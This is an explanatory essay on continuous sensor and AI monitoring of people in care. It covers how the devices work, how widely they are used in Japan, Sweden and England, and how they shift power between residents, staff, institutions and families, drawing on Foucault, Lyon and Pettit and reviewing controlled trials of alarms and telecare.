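# Continuous AI monitoring of people in care and its effects on the power of residents, staff, institutions and families

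## What continuous monitoring in care consists of, and who is affected

Continuous monitoring in care means observation by devices that run day and night, with software that passes on the signals that seem to need a person's attention. Care homes use it to find out quickly when a resident has fallen or left bed. Psychiatric wards use it to check a patient's breathing and pulse at night without opening the door, and families use it to monitor a parent who lives alone. The equipment ranges from a pressure mat under a mattress to a camera whose software estimates heart rate. The *CCTV guidance questionnaire*, an official UK consultation of care providers in 2026, also includes smart speakers and video-calling devices when someone uses them for monitoring.

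All of this equipment gives other people information about the person being monitored. Whether it leaves that person freer or more confined depends a good deal on who receives the information, what they do with it, and who agreed to the device.

### What the devices detect and miss

An ordinary CCTV camera records pictures and sometimes sound. It can show how a resident fell or how a carer treated her, but only if somebody watches the footage, live or later.

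A vision-based monitoring system uses software to read movement, location or vital signs from camera images. Oxevision, in use on psychiatric wards, is the best-known example in England. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's care regulator, updated its *Brief guide* for inspectors in August 2025. The guide describes infrared cameras that take vital signs from a distance and can store clips of up to 15 seconds, clear or blurred. Cameras can estimate a pulse because skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Infrared cameras work in the dark, and darkness gives little privacy. Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* that people and their activities remain identifiable in thermal images.

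Radar sensors send out radio waves and measure the reflections. They work in darkness and through clothing, and can pick up breathing and heartbeat. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses, and depth cameras measure how far away each surface is. None of these sensors needs to show a recognisable face. In the ward radar systems that CQC describes, staff see a stick figure or a dot. Furniture can block the signal, and a sensor fixed in a shared room picks up everyone in it. Lahr and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which radar detected falls with few mistakes, but also nursing-home experience in which more than half the alarms were false.

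Bed mats use pressure to detect whether a person is lying down, sitting or getting up, and they give a rough picture of sleep. They detect nothing once the person has walked away. On one geriatric ward, the nurses liked the system even though its false-alarm rate for attempts to leave bed was 32%.

Microphones can pick up a cry, a cough or a thud. In a study of ten older people, researchers measured walking patterns from the sound of footsteps alone. A quiet slide to the floor may make no sound that the software can detect. A microphone used to detect falls will also pick up conversation.

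Worn devices measure movement, pulse or sweat wherever the wearer goes, but they have to be charged and kept on. In *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 studies and found that compliance was a central difficulty, because people with dementia forget the device, take it off or resist it. The problem can be manageable. In one four-week study of 17 nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, it affected 11% of recordings. Locating devices, usually GPS trackers, show where a person is or send an alert when she crosses a boundary someone has set on a map, but they cannot distinguish a person who is lost from one who is out for a walk.

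Taking off a wearable sensor is a crude but real way to refuse monitoring. Lahr and colleagues observe that a person can avoid an ambient sensor fixed in the room only by withholding consent or staying out of range. People also forget that the sensor is there.

### One fall, from signal to record

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with moderate dementia sleeps in a care home room with a radar sensor on the wall. At 2.40 am she gets up to go to the toilet and falls beside the bed.

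The sensor picks up the change in reflections, but there is nothing yet for a person to look at. The home's management chose the device and decided where to hang it, and the woman has no switch to turn it off. A badly placed wardrobe could leave that patch of floor out of range.

Software then compares the signal with patterns from earlier falls and classes the event as a fall if the match is close enough. The manufacturer trained the software, and either the manufacturer or the home sets the threshold. A low threshold catches more falls but produces more false alerts. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans warn in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) that fall detection calibrated on younger or healthier bodies may misread the movements of frail older people. The night staff cannot see or correct the classification, so if the software classes a fall as sitting down, nobody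 comes until the next round.

This time the system classes the event correctly and sends a message to the phones of the two carers on duty. A manager chose the recipients beforehand, and the message may also go to a screen in the office or a relative's phone. The carers can accept the alert, mute it or leave it to each other. After enough false alerts, people start to answer slowly or not at all, which is called alert fatigue.

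One of them walks to the room and helps the woman up. If the sensor had signalled when the woman first sat up, the carer might have arrived in time to prevent the fall. She could then have steadied the woman on the way to the toilet or steered her back to bed. Lahr and colleagues want alarms to support what the person is trying to do. They add that Swiss law does not treat such sensors as a restriction on freedom of movement, although what staff do in response may be one. Whether the same sensor helps or restricts the woman depends on what the carer does and whether she has time to do it well.

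An alert typically leaves a log of when it was raised and when somebody answered it, and a camera system may also keep a clip. The carer writes her own note. The manager can read all of this in the morning, and the supplier's technicians may have access too. According to Lahr and colleagues, storage ranges from none to a cloud server abroad under unclear rules. Whoever controls the retention settings, normally the home and its supplier, can delete the log. The carer normally cannot, although it shows how long she took to respond, and neither can the woman, who may not know it exists.

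### Who looks, and when

Cameras in care can be used in different ways, the simplest of which is live viewing. Socialstyrelsen's *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study of three municipalities by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, describes how live viewing replaces night visits to people at home. A camera comes on at an agreed time for anything from a few seconds to a minute. A viewer who cannot see the person may wait and look again before sending out the night patrol. In one municipality the patrol does the checks on work phones, in another night staff at a care home do them, and in the third an outside company does. A municipal case officer decides whether someone gets camera checks or visits, and reviews the decision every year or every second year. This is a borderline case of continuous monitoring, because a person starts each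 check and the camera is off in between.

A manager, a relative or the police may later use recorded footage to find out what happened, even if nobody watched it at the time. That makes it prone to function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the original one. CQC says that contactless monitoring on psychiatric wards is a therapeutic tool and should not also serve as CCTV to guard against abuse, except in exceptional circumstances such as corroborating an allegation against staff.

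With automatic alerts, software runs all the time and people look only when it sends one. Most of the device types above now work this way.

Daily summaries written by AI are newer. A language model condenses hours of readings into a few sentences about how a person slept, moved and ate, which a nurse or a daughter in another city can read. *EchoScriptor* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with household sound alone. Twenty participants rated its accounts of ten videos of household activity nearly as useful as summaries written by people, but this small test gives little evidence of accuracy over months in a real home. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues worry that such summaries can "speak for" a person with dementia and reduce her to patterns and risk scores. Summaries are also harder to check than alerts. A carer discovers that an alert was false when she opens the door, but a daughter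 who reads that her mother was restless yesterday has no easy way to find out whether that is true.

### How this differs from an hourly check

A carer who looks in on a resident for thirty seconds every hour observes her for twelve minutes a day, less than one per cent of the time. A sensor observes her continuously while she is in range. She can usually tell when the carer is there, but because the sensor does not come and go, she can never be sure of being alone.

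Carers forget most of what they see and write down a line or two, whereas machine records accumulate, and software can search them for patterns that nobody was looking for when the readings came in. Kadem and colleagues describe a case in which sensors monitored the sleep, outings, hygiene and cooking of a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease for 490 days. Most of the patterns matched what a nurse had learned from regular interviews, but the sensors also picked up changes the nurse had not yet identified, including a shift in what the woman did after preparing meals. This information could help a doctor a great deal, but it is also far more than most people would expect a visitor to know about them.

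Sensor data can also reach more people than a night carer's observations, which mostly stay in the building. It can go to a regional office, a manufacturer and several relatives at once.

Unlike a sensor, a visiting carer can notice that a resident is cold or frightened, and the resident can talk to her, ask for water or send her away. Socialstyrelsen found that camera checks can increase the risk of loneliness and make it harder to follow how a person is doing, because staff visit less often. But visits can be intrusive too, and it also found that some people slept better and felt they had more privacy when no stranger came into their bedroom at night.

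### The four parties

The people monitored are residents in care homes, patients on hospital wards and older people in private homes. Both they and the others involved can care about privacy as well as safety. Some people in the Swedish case study felt safer and more independent with a camera, while others felt less safe or felt they had less privacy. Lahr and colleagues note that patients may accept an intrusion because it reduces the burden on their families.

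Staff want fewer unnecessary walks down the corridor and less fear of finding someone on the floor. In an unpublished survey that Lahr and colleagues describe, all 11 nurses from a Swiss old-age psychiatric ward were open to using sensors, and they saw the main benefit at night. They agreed much less on what information a sensor should provide. Eleven nurses on one ward is very weak evidence, but their disagreement makes sense, since an alert that helps one nurse interrupts another. Sensors also monitor staff. The data could expose a carer's mistake or the length of her break, or clear her of a false accusation.

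Institutions (care-home operators, hospitals and the public bodies that pay them) want safety they can demonstrate at a price they can afford. SNS (2026), a Swedish policy research institute, lists hoped-for savings from more productive staff, fewer costly falls, and later moves from home care into more expensive care homes. It cites an estimate of 1.4 billion kronor in efficiency gains from digital night supervision. Japan's health and labour ministry, MHLW, has calculated how many more residents each night worker could cover with a monitoring device at every bed. Health Innovation Network's *Using technology to detect and prevent falls in care homes* (2025) summarises a roundtable at which English care providers and public bodies reported fewer night-time falls and better sleep, but also gaps in funding and evidence. Institutions decide whether to give the time saved back to residents or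 cut the staffing budget.

Families want reassurance, and many want relief from a constant duty. Lahr and colleagues mention curiosity as another motive for wanting monitoring data. Monitoring can provide reassurance and relief, but Socialstyrelsen found that some relatives worried more once visits stopped and took on more of the work of noticing when something had changed.

The manufacturers of monitoring systems write the software, may have access to the data, and usually draft terms of use that shift responsibility for failures to the customer.

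### Dependence, capacity and decisions by proxy

People in care are less able than most to escape or object to unwelcome monitoring. A resident who needs help to get out of bed cannot easily leave or unplug a device, and she may hesitate to complain because she relies on the staff who receive its alerts. A detained psychiatric patient cannot leave at all. A resident's bedroom is also a workplace that staff have good reasons to enter and their employer has reasons to equip, so the resident has less control over it than a householder has over a home.

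Many of the people being monitored also have an impairment that affects their ability to consent. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice. It is judged separately for each decision, at the time the decision is made. The woman in the example may be able to say that she wants no camera in the bathroom, but unable to weigh up whether to accept a radar sensor that sends data to a company she has never heard of. She may also manage a conversation in the morning that she could not manage in the evening.

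When a person lacks the capacity to make a decision, a proxy makes it for her. Depending on the country's law, the proxy may be a relative, an attorney she appointed earlier, a guardian, a professional or a court. The proxy may try to infer what she would have chosen from what she said or how she lived, or may ask what would be best for her now. These approaches can lead to different decisions, since a woman who guarded her privacy all her life might have refused a sensor that would benefit her medically. Proxies can also have interests of their own. For example, a daughter who consents to a sensor for her mother may sleep better because of it.

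As dementia progresses, Lahr and colleagues write, the need for monitoring grows while the ability to consent shrinks. They conclude that staff should use an unobtrusive bed-exit sensor for a patient who is at high risk of falling and cannot consent, because it is presumably in her interest. CQC records objections from campaigners, who call the blanket use of monitoring on psychiatric wards an unauthorised and unjustifiable restrictive practice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns an individually assessed patient and a device that produces no picture, and the second concerns cameras installed for everybody. Consent given once is not enough either. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues stress that a person with dementia may be unable to withdraw meaningfully, and Swedish users of night cameras and their relatives told Socialstyrelsen that some people, mainly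 those with cognitive impairment, find the camera checks hard to understand.

### How common monitoring was in 2025 and 2026

Official figures show that monitoring is widespread and growing, although each country counts something different. In Japan, MHLW's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a survey from autumn 2025, found monitoring devices in 47.2% of residential and overnight services, up from 30.0% in fiscal year 2022.

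Socialstyrelsen's *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026* (2026) draws on answers from 255 Swedish municipalities, 88% of the total. Of these, 86% offered or were testing digital night supervision for older people at home, and 59% had it in care homes, up from 44% in 2021. Simpler sensors, such as door and movement alarms, were in use in care homes in 99% of the municipalities. Far fewer people were involved than these percentages suggest. Only 5,105 people living at home had digital night supervision, and 8,341 had a GPS alarm, 54% more than a year earlier. Socialstyrelsen advises great caution with these head counts because spot checks have found errors.

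The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,085 responding providers in England used monitoring equipment with sensors in early 2025. Taking part was voluntary, and most respondents provided care in people's own homes. The department warns against using the findings to plan for the whole sector, because of the number of responses and because it could not tell whether a manager was answering for one location or a whole organisation. On psychiatric wards, the Care Quality Commission describes contactless monitoring as widespread since at least 2018, but gives no number. Evidence of effectiveness has lagged behind use. *Adopting and Embedding Home Sensors in Social Care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) describes work with three English local authorities that were already using home sensors,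 and notes that what was known about effectiveness came from feasibility pilots.

In the Japanese survey, 36% of services with monitoring devices had made regular night rounds less frequent and 3% had cut night staff, though this part of the survey over-represents services that claim extra payments for using technology. A fifth no longer made regular rounds even for residents who need visits at night, and instead went to individual rooms when, for example, a sensor reacted. When the ministry asked what had prompted the purchase, 51% cited managers' proposals, 40% subsidies and 34% suggestions from care staff. The possible answers did not include a request from a resident or family.

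## How being watched could change power: the theoretical accounts

A manager who puts sensors in every bedroom changes what staff know about residents at night. Whether this also changes who has power over whom depends on the definition of power, and people who argue about monitoring often use different definitions.

One kind of power is over decisions, such as whether a resident gets up, goes out or has a bath tonight. Another is power over routines, meaning the options on offer and the hours and rules around them. A resident may be free to choose between going to bed at eight and at nine, even though nobody has asked whether she wants to go to bed at all. A third kind is credibility, the power to have one's account of events believed. A resident who says that a carer was rough with her has very little credibility if the manager attributes her account to her dementia.

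A single device can increase a resident's power in one respect and reduce it in another. A camera might make her complaint more credible, for example, but also give staff more say over when she leaves her room.

### Foucault: watching as discipline

The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the most famous account of watching as power. His *"Panopticism" from "Discipline & Punish"* (2008), a chapter reprinted from a 1975 book, begins with seventeenth-century orders for a town struck by plague, in which a daily roll call is both a welfare check and a means of control. An official locks each family into its house and returns every day to call everyone to the window by name. If someone does not appear, he asks why, and so discovers the sick and the dead. His reports go up to magistrates, who control all medical treatment.

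Foucault then turns to the Panopticon, a building designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century. Backlit cells form a ring around a central tower, and blinds hide whoever is in the tower. The inmate can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone is looking, so he behaves as if someone were. Supervision therefore works even when the tower is empty, heavy locks become unnecessary, and a few people can control many. The inmate, in Foucault's words, is "the object of information, never a subject in communication". Bentham also considered listening pipes from the cells but dropped them, perhaps, Foucault suggests, because the prisoners could have heard the inspector too, a problem that a bedroom microphone avoids.

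Foucault lists patients among the people who might occupy the Panopticon's cells, but his account fits care only in part. The mechanism depends on people knowing about the surveillance. A resident with dementia who has forgotten the sensor, or never understood it, has no reason to behave differently because of it. The account applies much better to a night carer who knows that the system logs her response times. The mechanism also requires some behaviour that the people in charge want to impose. A fall sensor has no such purpose until staff start to treat getting up alone as misbehaviour.

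### Lyon: care and control

David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, defines surveillance neutrally in *Surveillance* (2022), as routine, systematic and close attention to details about people in order to influence, manage, protect or direct them. Continuous monitoring in care fits this definition, however kind the intention, so calling it surveillance is not in itself a criticism. Lyon also notes that researchers who prefer the word "monitoring" are mainly concerned with effectiveness, while those who prefer "surveillance" stress power and resistance.

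In an earlier essay, *Surveillance, Power and Everyday Life* (2010), Lyon argued that the Panopticon leaves out much of what modern systems do. Watching matters less than processing data, which lets organisations sort people into categories and treat them accordingly. Suppose a home's software places a resident in a high-risk group for falls, and the home bars everyone in that group from going into the garden alone. She loses that option even though nobody made a decision about her in particular. This is power over routines, and unlike Foucault's discipline, it works just as well on someone who doesn't know the sensor exists.

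Lyon accepts that new devices can also strengthen the people being watched, as when ordinary people use phone cameras to record those in authority. He adds that such efforts are neither as routine nor as well resourced as institutional surveillance. A relative who hides a camera in a bedroom to catch an abusive carer is in a similar position. Lyon is right that surveillance mixes care and control, but we can't predict from that alone which will prevail in a given home.

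### Pettit: the doorkeeper

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, argues in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, even if the agent never uses that power and the person doesn't know about it. Interference includes force, penalties and deception, as well as agenda-setting that removes an option before anyone can choose it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he imagines a person who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion and so remains in charge however easily she walks through.

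Domination comes in degrees, and it is greater when the other agent could interfere with little difficulty or danger. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people are secure enough. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. A resident fails the test if she has good reason to keep quiet about a night carer because that carer answers her alerts.

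Pettit's view conflicts with much of the ethical writing on sensors. Lahr and colleagues hold that sensors affect autonomy only indirectly, through what carers do with the information, at least if autonomy means that nobody interferes with one's actions. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than that. On his view, a sensor can make a resident less free even on a night when nobody acts on it. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) makes a similar argument about privacy, that patients are harmed when they become more exposed to scrutiny, even if no one looks at their data.

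Pettit distinguishes helping people from dominating them with the example of life-savers whom a council hires to patrol a beach, with ready plans for rescuing swimmers in trouble. The life-savers would dominate the bathers if, for example, they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Night staff who come when a resident falls are like life-savers following a rescue plan. If the staff can also decide, as they see fit, which residents are steady enough to leave their rooms, they have the kind of power that would let the life-savers dominate the bathers.

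The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that domination on this definition is everywhere, since any group could in principle join forces against anyone. Pettit replies that an agent who can interfere, and knows it, is different from the possibility that such an agent might one day exist. By that reasoning, a home that might buy cameras next year does not yet have the power over its residents that it would have with a camera installed and a manager who knows how to switch it on.

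A harder problem is that Pettit's theory does not clearly cover many people in care. He describes a free society as one that gives free status at least to its "adult, able-minded" members, and he says that a person who is incapable of taking an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice. Many residents fall between these two cases. Pettit also lists infirmity among the things that expose people to domination, so the theory explains well why dependence is dangerous, but it gives much less help in deciding how far others should defer to someone whose judgement is failing.

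### The argument that monitoring empowers residents

1. Residents are weak partly because nobody sees what happens to them. A fall may go unnoticed for hours, and a complaint about a carer is one person's word against another's.
2. A device that runs all the time can supply evidence that does not depend on the resident's memory or reputation.
3. It can bring help when she is unable to call.
4. If help comes quickly, the home can give up stricter precautions such as locked doors and physical restraint.
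5. A person who can prove mistreatment, get help and move about has more power over her own life.

Lahr and colleagues support the point about restraint, writing that sensors do most for autonomy when they replace measures that restrict it more.

The best objection is that this shows other people gaining the ability to act for the resident, not the resident gaining power herself. The home holds the evidence and may choose not to look at it. It unlocked the door and can lock it again, so she may be treated better but remain just as dependent.

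This objection is serious, but it gives too little weight to the help that monitoring can provide. If a sensor brings a carer in time to prevent a broken hip, the resident avoids months of greater dependence and keeps the ability to walk, which she needs to make use of her freedom to go out. Pettit himself holds that infirmity exposes people to domination, so preventing it has some value even by his standard.

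### The argument that monitoring subordinates residents

1. Information about a person makes it easier to intervene in her life.
2. The information flows one way. The resident does not see the screen and cannot tell who is looking at it.
3. She cannot effectively refuse. The sensor is fixed to her wall, she has nowhere else to go, and a proxy may have agreed to it for her.
4. She cannot correct the record, because she has never seen it and people tend to trust it over her.
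5. Someone whom others can observe and interfere with at will, and who cannot look back, refuse or answer, is under their power, even if they are kind.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that residents depended on staff long before care homes had radar sensors. Staff could already enter bedrooms, set bedtimes and lock doors, and nobody recorded how they used those powers. A sensor may produce a home's first evidence of how staff use them.

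In Bentham's plan, as Foucault describes it, the director can watch nurses and doctors as well as patients from the tower, and an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can judge the director. Any member of the public may also come in and see how the place is run, which was meant to prevent tyranny. If monitoring in care worked as Bentham intended, it would put a check on power that had none, and unchecked power is what Pettit means by domination.

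This reply works only if outsiders can see the records. Bentham's visitors could walk into the tower, but a care home's logs normally stay with the home and its supplier. The reply does show that the argument is about a common way of setting up monitoring rather than about sensors themselves. If a home let a resident see the screen, switch the monitoring off and add her own version to the log, the case against monitoring her would lose most of its force.

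### A walk at three in the morning

Suppose an 81-year-old retired baker with early dementia lives in a care home. He got up at three in the morning for most of his working life, still wakes then, and likes to walk alone through the garden and down the lane. He once got lost, and a neighbour brought him back. On most days he can explain that he might fall or get lost and that he would rather take the risk.

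Much of the disagreement about tracking depends on whether people imagine it replacing a locked door or adding supervision where the door was already open. Suppose a care home has been locking its front door every night, which stops a resident from taking his usual walk. If the home now opens the door and gives him a locating device that alerts staff when he passes the end of the lane, he can take his walk again. If the door was always open and the home introduces the same device because his son is worried, he can no longer walk unsupervised.

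By Pettit's measure, the home had power over the baker's walk in both versions, since it could always have locked the door. The device makes that power easier to use. A carer who once had to notice an empty bed now gets a message and can fetch him within minutes, so it matters whether anything limits her discretion. The baker might have drawn the boundary himself, or a written plan might allow staff to bring him back only if he has fallen, crossed the boundary or gone out in freezing weather, with someone from outside the home reviewing each occasion. Pettit does not count a hindrance as a loss of freedom if it is subject to the person's own will, so the home hardly dominates the baker through a tracker he can choose to leave on the bedside table. This solution weakens as his memory gets worse, because staff can no longer tell whether he refused the device or forgot it.

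The routines around the walk matter too. Somebody set the boundary at the end of the lane and decided that every alert needs a response. Perhaps nobody asked whether a carer could sometimes walk with him, or whether he would like to help in the kitchen when the cook arrives at five.

Tracking can also change whom people believe. The log shows that the resident stood still near the bridge for 25 minutes. He says he was watching the river. The manager, who has the map in front of her, concludes that he was lost and moves the boundary back to the garden gate. She may be right, but he has not seen the map, and before the tracker she would have had to ask him where he had been.

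Neither argument holds for monitoring in general. The device adds to the baker's power if it replaces something stricter and staff are not free to respond to it however they like. Otherwise he has less say, though he may be safer.

### Five predictions

If watching shifts power away from residents in the ways these accounts describe, five things should show up in studies of real homes, wards and families.

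If Foucault is right, people who are watched will restrict what they do. Residents might undress in the bathroom, stop having visitors in their room or stay in bed to avoid setting off an alert. Because the mechanism he describes depends on people knowing they are watched, the effect should be stronger in staff and in residents who understand the device than in residents who forget it. Evidence that people who knew about the monitoring went on as before or became more active would count against the prediction. If people who were unaware of it changed just as much, something other than the feeling of being watched would have to explain the change.

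If this account is right, staff will attend to alerts and records at the expense of the people in front of them. Lahr and colleagues warn that a system in which only an alarm prompts contact may reduce social interaction during the day. Residents who are lonely or in pain but rarely trigger an alert would lose the most. Evidence that staff spent at least as much time as before with residents who had raised no alert would count against the account.

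One prediction is that institutions will use sensors to replace staff. Foucault lists among the Panopticon's advantages that fewer people can supervise more. Sparrow and Hatherley, writing about doctors, give an economic reason: managers can easily count patients treated, while care is subtle and hard to measure, so hospitals may use the time AI saves to treat more patients. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues fear that social robots and conversational agents could legitimise lower staffing in dementia care. The Japanese figures only partly fit the prediction so far, because many more services had reduced their night rounds than had cut night staff. Stable staffing over several years, with the saved hours going to residents, would count against the prediction. Low staffing alone would be weak evidence for it, because homes may buy sensors when they cannot recruit.

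Monitoring is likely to give families more leverage over both the home and the resident. A daughter with footage can confront a manager who used to dismiss her concerns, and she can ring her mother to ask why she was up at four. Lahr and colleagues expect that patients may become more dependent on relatives who hold more data about them. The prediction would be wrong about homes if they ignored what families found or kept the data from them. It would be wrong about residents if they controlled what their relatives could see, or if relatives with access interfered less because they worried less.

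The final prediction is that records will displace testimony. When a log and a resident disagree, people will believe the log, and when there is no log, they will hesitate to believe the resident. Footage that proves a resident right about an abusive carer is ambiguous evidence, because it helps her greatly but may also teach people to wait for footage before believing residents. Better evidence against the prediction would be cases in which staff or investigators corrected a record because a resident disputed it, or acted on her word when the sensors had registered nothing. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues point out that carefully designed AI could help people with dementia express their preferences. If such systems became common, residents might be heard more than before.

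## What controlled trials found about alarms, sensors and telecare

Much of the case for monitoring rests on the claim that it makes people safer or lets them stay in their own homes for longer. Controlled trials are the best test of this, because falls vary a good deal from month to month and a ward may buy sensors just after a bad spell, so comparing before with after can mislead. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System*, a 2026 paper from a Swiss hospital, cites a 1988 study in which night-time falls dropped by 53% after staff began using infrared bed sensors. But according to Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, no randomised trial of alarms on their own has found a significant effect on falls or injuries.

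### Staying at home with dementia

The ATTILA trial tested whether telecare, meaning alarms and sensors in the home with a response service behind them, delays the move into a care home. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports on 495 people with dementia or similar difficulties, recruited in 11 English local authority areas between 2013 and 2016. Each person was assessed for technology that might help, then randomly assigned to get either all of it (248 people) or only a basic package (247 people).

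The basic package consisted of smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, a key safe and a pendant alarm. So the trial compared more technology with less, and people in the basic group could still call for help. A pendant sends a signal only when its wearer presses it, unlike a sensor that monitors her all day.

Over the follow-up, 200 people moved into care. The main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in the two groups moved, with a ratio below 1 meaning that those with the full package moved more slowly. The trial's full report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), gives an unadjusted ratio of 0.76. By chance, the people with the full package were less impaired at the start, and adjusting for this raised the ratio to 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.12. The data therefore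 fit anything from a substantial delay to a slightly faster move. Falls that counted as serious adverse events affected 86 people with the full package and 88 with the basic one.

Fewer people with the full package moved into care because they could no longer manage daily tasks (14 against 29) or because they wandered (5 against 13), but more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4). Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made people more aware of danger and so cut short some people's independence. Critics of monitoring would expect this, since a daughter who learns that her mother was at the front door at 3 am has a new reason to look for a care home. But the difference rests on only 16 people, and safety was one of several reasons the researchers compared, so it could easily be due to chance.

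People with the full package also rated their own health-related quality of life lower after two years than the comparison group did, while the ratings that others gave on their behalf showed no difference. This is only weak evidence that the technology bothered people in ways their relatives did not notice, because many people's own ratings were missing and the change in ratings since the start did not differ between the groups.

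Defenders of telecare can fairly object that ATTILA tested telecare done badly, because the devices that professionals recommended often did not match the needs identified in the assessment. Howard and colleagues answer that English councils provide telecare in much the same way. Both points seem right to me. The trial is a good guide for a council deciding whether to expand an ordinary telecare service, but it is of little use for predicting what a carefully chosen device might do for one person.

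### Sensors that report to relatives

ATTILA found no difference in caregivers' burden, depression or anxiety over 24 weeks. An American trial looked more closely at whether monitoring technology helps caregivers, using a system more like today's. *Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* (Gaugler, Zmora and colleagues, 2021) followed 179 family caregivers for 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned 88 to receive motion sensors for the home of the person with dementia, in places such as the bed, the toilet, the fridge and the front door. Software identified the person's usual pattern and alerted the caregiver when something departed from it. The other 91 got monthly phone calls from the research staff.

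The sensors had no significant effect on how overloaded or trapped caregivers felt, or on their symptoms of depression. The trial could detect only moderate or large effects. The researchers had also hoped caregivers would become more confident and competent, but their scores changed too little over time for the planned analysis.

Many caregivers still liked the system. At 18 months they agreed, on average, that the alerts were helpful. But only 42 of the original 88 filled in that questionnaire, and people who had given up on the sensors were probably less likely to do so. One woman said the system had given her family the confidence to keep a relative at home for longer. Another caregiver, aged 88, spent six days in hospital after a heart attack and heard nothing from the system. Many others switched the sensors off or did nothing about the alerts.

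A later analysis of the same trial, *A Mixed-Methods, Randomized, Controlled Evaluation of Remote Activity Monitoring* (Gaugler, Rosebush and colleagues, 2022), was more favourable. It found lower odds of emergency department visits and less frequent falls among people with sensors. The result for falls is exactly at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers looked at several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would reach that threshold by chance. But caregivers with sensors should have heard about more falls, so the lower count is hard to explain by reporting alone and is worth testing in a second trial.

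### Bed alarms in hospital

Ronald Shorr of the University of Florida and colleagues published a much larger trial in 2012, covering 27,672 patients on 16 nursing units of one city hospital over 18 months. On half the units, staff received training and technical support to use bed alarms. The other units had alarms too, but nobody promoted them. Staff used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days in the first group of units and on fewer than 2 in the second.

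Fall rates did not differ significantly between units that promoted alarms and units that did not. The ratio comparing the change in fall rates was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.53. Injuries and the number of patients whom staff physically restrained did not differ significantly either. But even the units that promoted alarms used them on only about 6% of patient-days. The trial tested a hospital's decision to encourage alarms, so a benefit to the few patients who had them might not have shown up in the average.

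David Oliver, a visiting professor of medicine for older people at City University, London, similarly said "the question has not been settled" in Medical Xpress' *Bed alarms not proven to prevent patient falls in hospitals, researchers say* (2012), which also raised the idea of randomising individual patients. Later evidence has not shown that the alarms prevent falls. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that pooled two hospital trials and found a relative risk of falling of 0.93, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.24, which is too wide to show whether alarms reduce or increase falls. It also cites a trial of bed alarms with wireless motion sensors in which the odds of falling went up, though not significantly.

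The same Australian group then tested what happens when wards cut back on alarms or give them up, in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Over ten months, 18 Melbourne wards that used alarms a lot switched, at randomly chosen dates, to using either few alarms or none. The researchers wanted to show that this did not increase falls by more than a fixed margin. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals voted to set that margin at two extra falls per 1,000 bed-days, on wards that had about ten. The margin is a value judgement, and patients who had broken a hip or been woken by alarms every night might have voted for a different one.

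Cutting back on alarms narrowly passed the test, with a best estimate of 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed-days and an upper limit of 2.00. Eliminating them did not pass, with an estimate of 0.90 extra falls and an upper limit of 3.68. Patients on the wards without alarms reported less disturbance from them at night but did not rate their sleep better overall. The wards did not follow the plan closely, and those meant to have no alarms met that goal in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. I read this as decent evidence that hospitals can use far fewer pressure-pad alarms, but weak evidence about abolishing them.

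### Few trials have tested AI monitoring

All the Melbourne wards used pressure pads. Pu and colleagues accept that other sensors might do better if they gave staff more time to arrive without adding false alerts. Newer systems are meant to do this. They can use radar or a camera with trained software to try to distinguish a person getting up from one turning over, and can also recognise a fall elsewhere in the room.

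Whether this leads to fewer falls is still largely unknown. No published randomised trial of AI fall detection in care homes appears to have used falls as the outcome. Of the 48 sensing studies that Kadem and colleagues reviewed, 29 were about developing and validating the technology and 19 about users' experiences and putting it into practice.

The closest evidence on continuous AI monitoring comes from a pair of randomised trials of People Power Caregiver, a set of home sensors linked to AI that alerts family caregivers to unusual behaviour. *In-Home Assistive Technology Protects Dementia Caregivers from Worsening Sleep Efficiency* (Scheffer, Levan and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit for caregivers' sleep, which matters to families but is not evidence that the person with dementia is safer. A companion paper, *Evaluating In-Home Assistive Technology for Dementia Caregivers* (Chen, Scheffer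 and colleagues, 2024), has eight authors, three of whom work for the product's maker, Care Daily. *Potential for reducing immobility times of a mobility monitor in-bed sensor system* (Ziegler, Schmoor and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a bed sensor in a German hospital, but the outcome was how long patients lay still.

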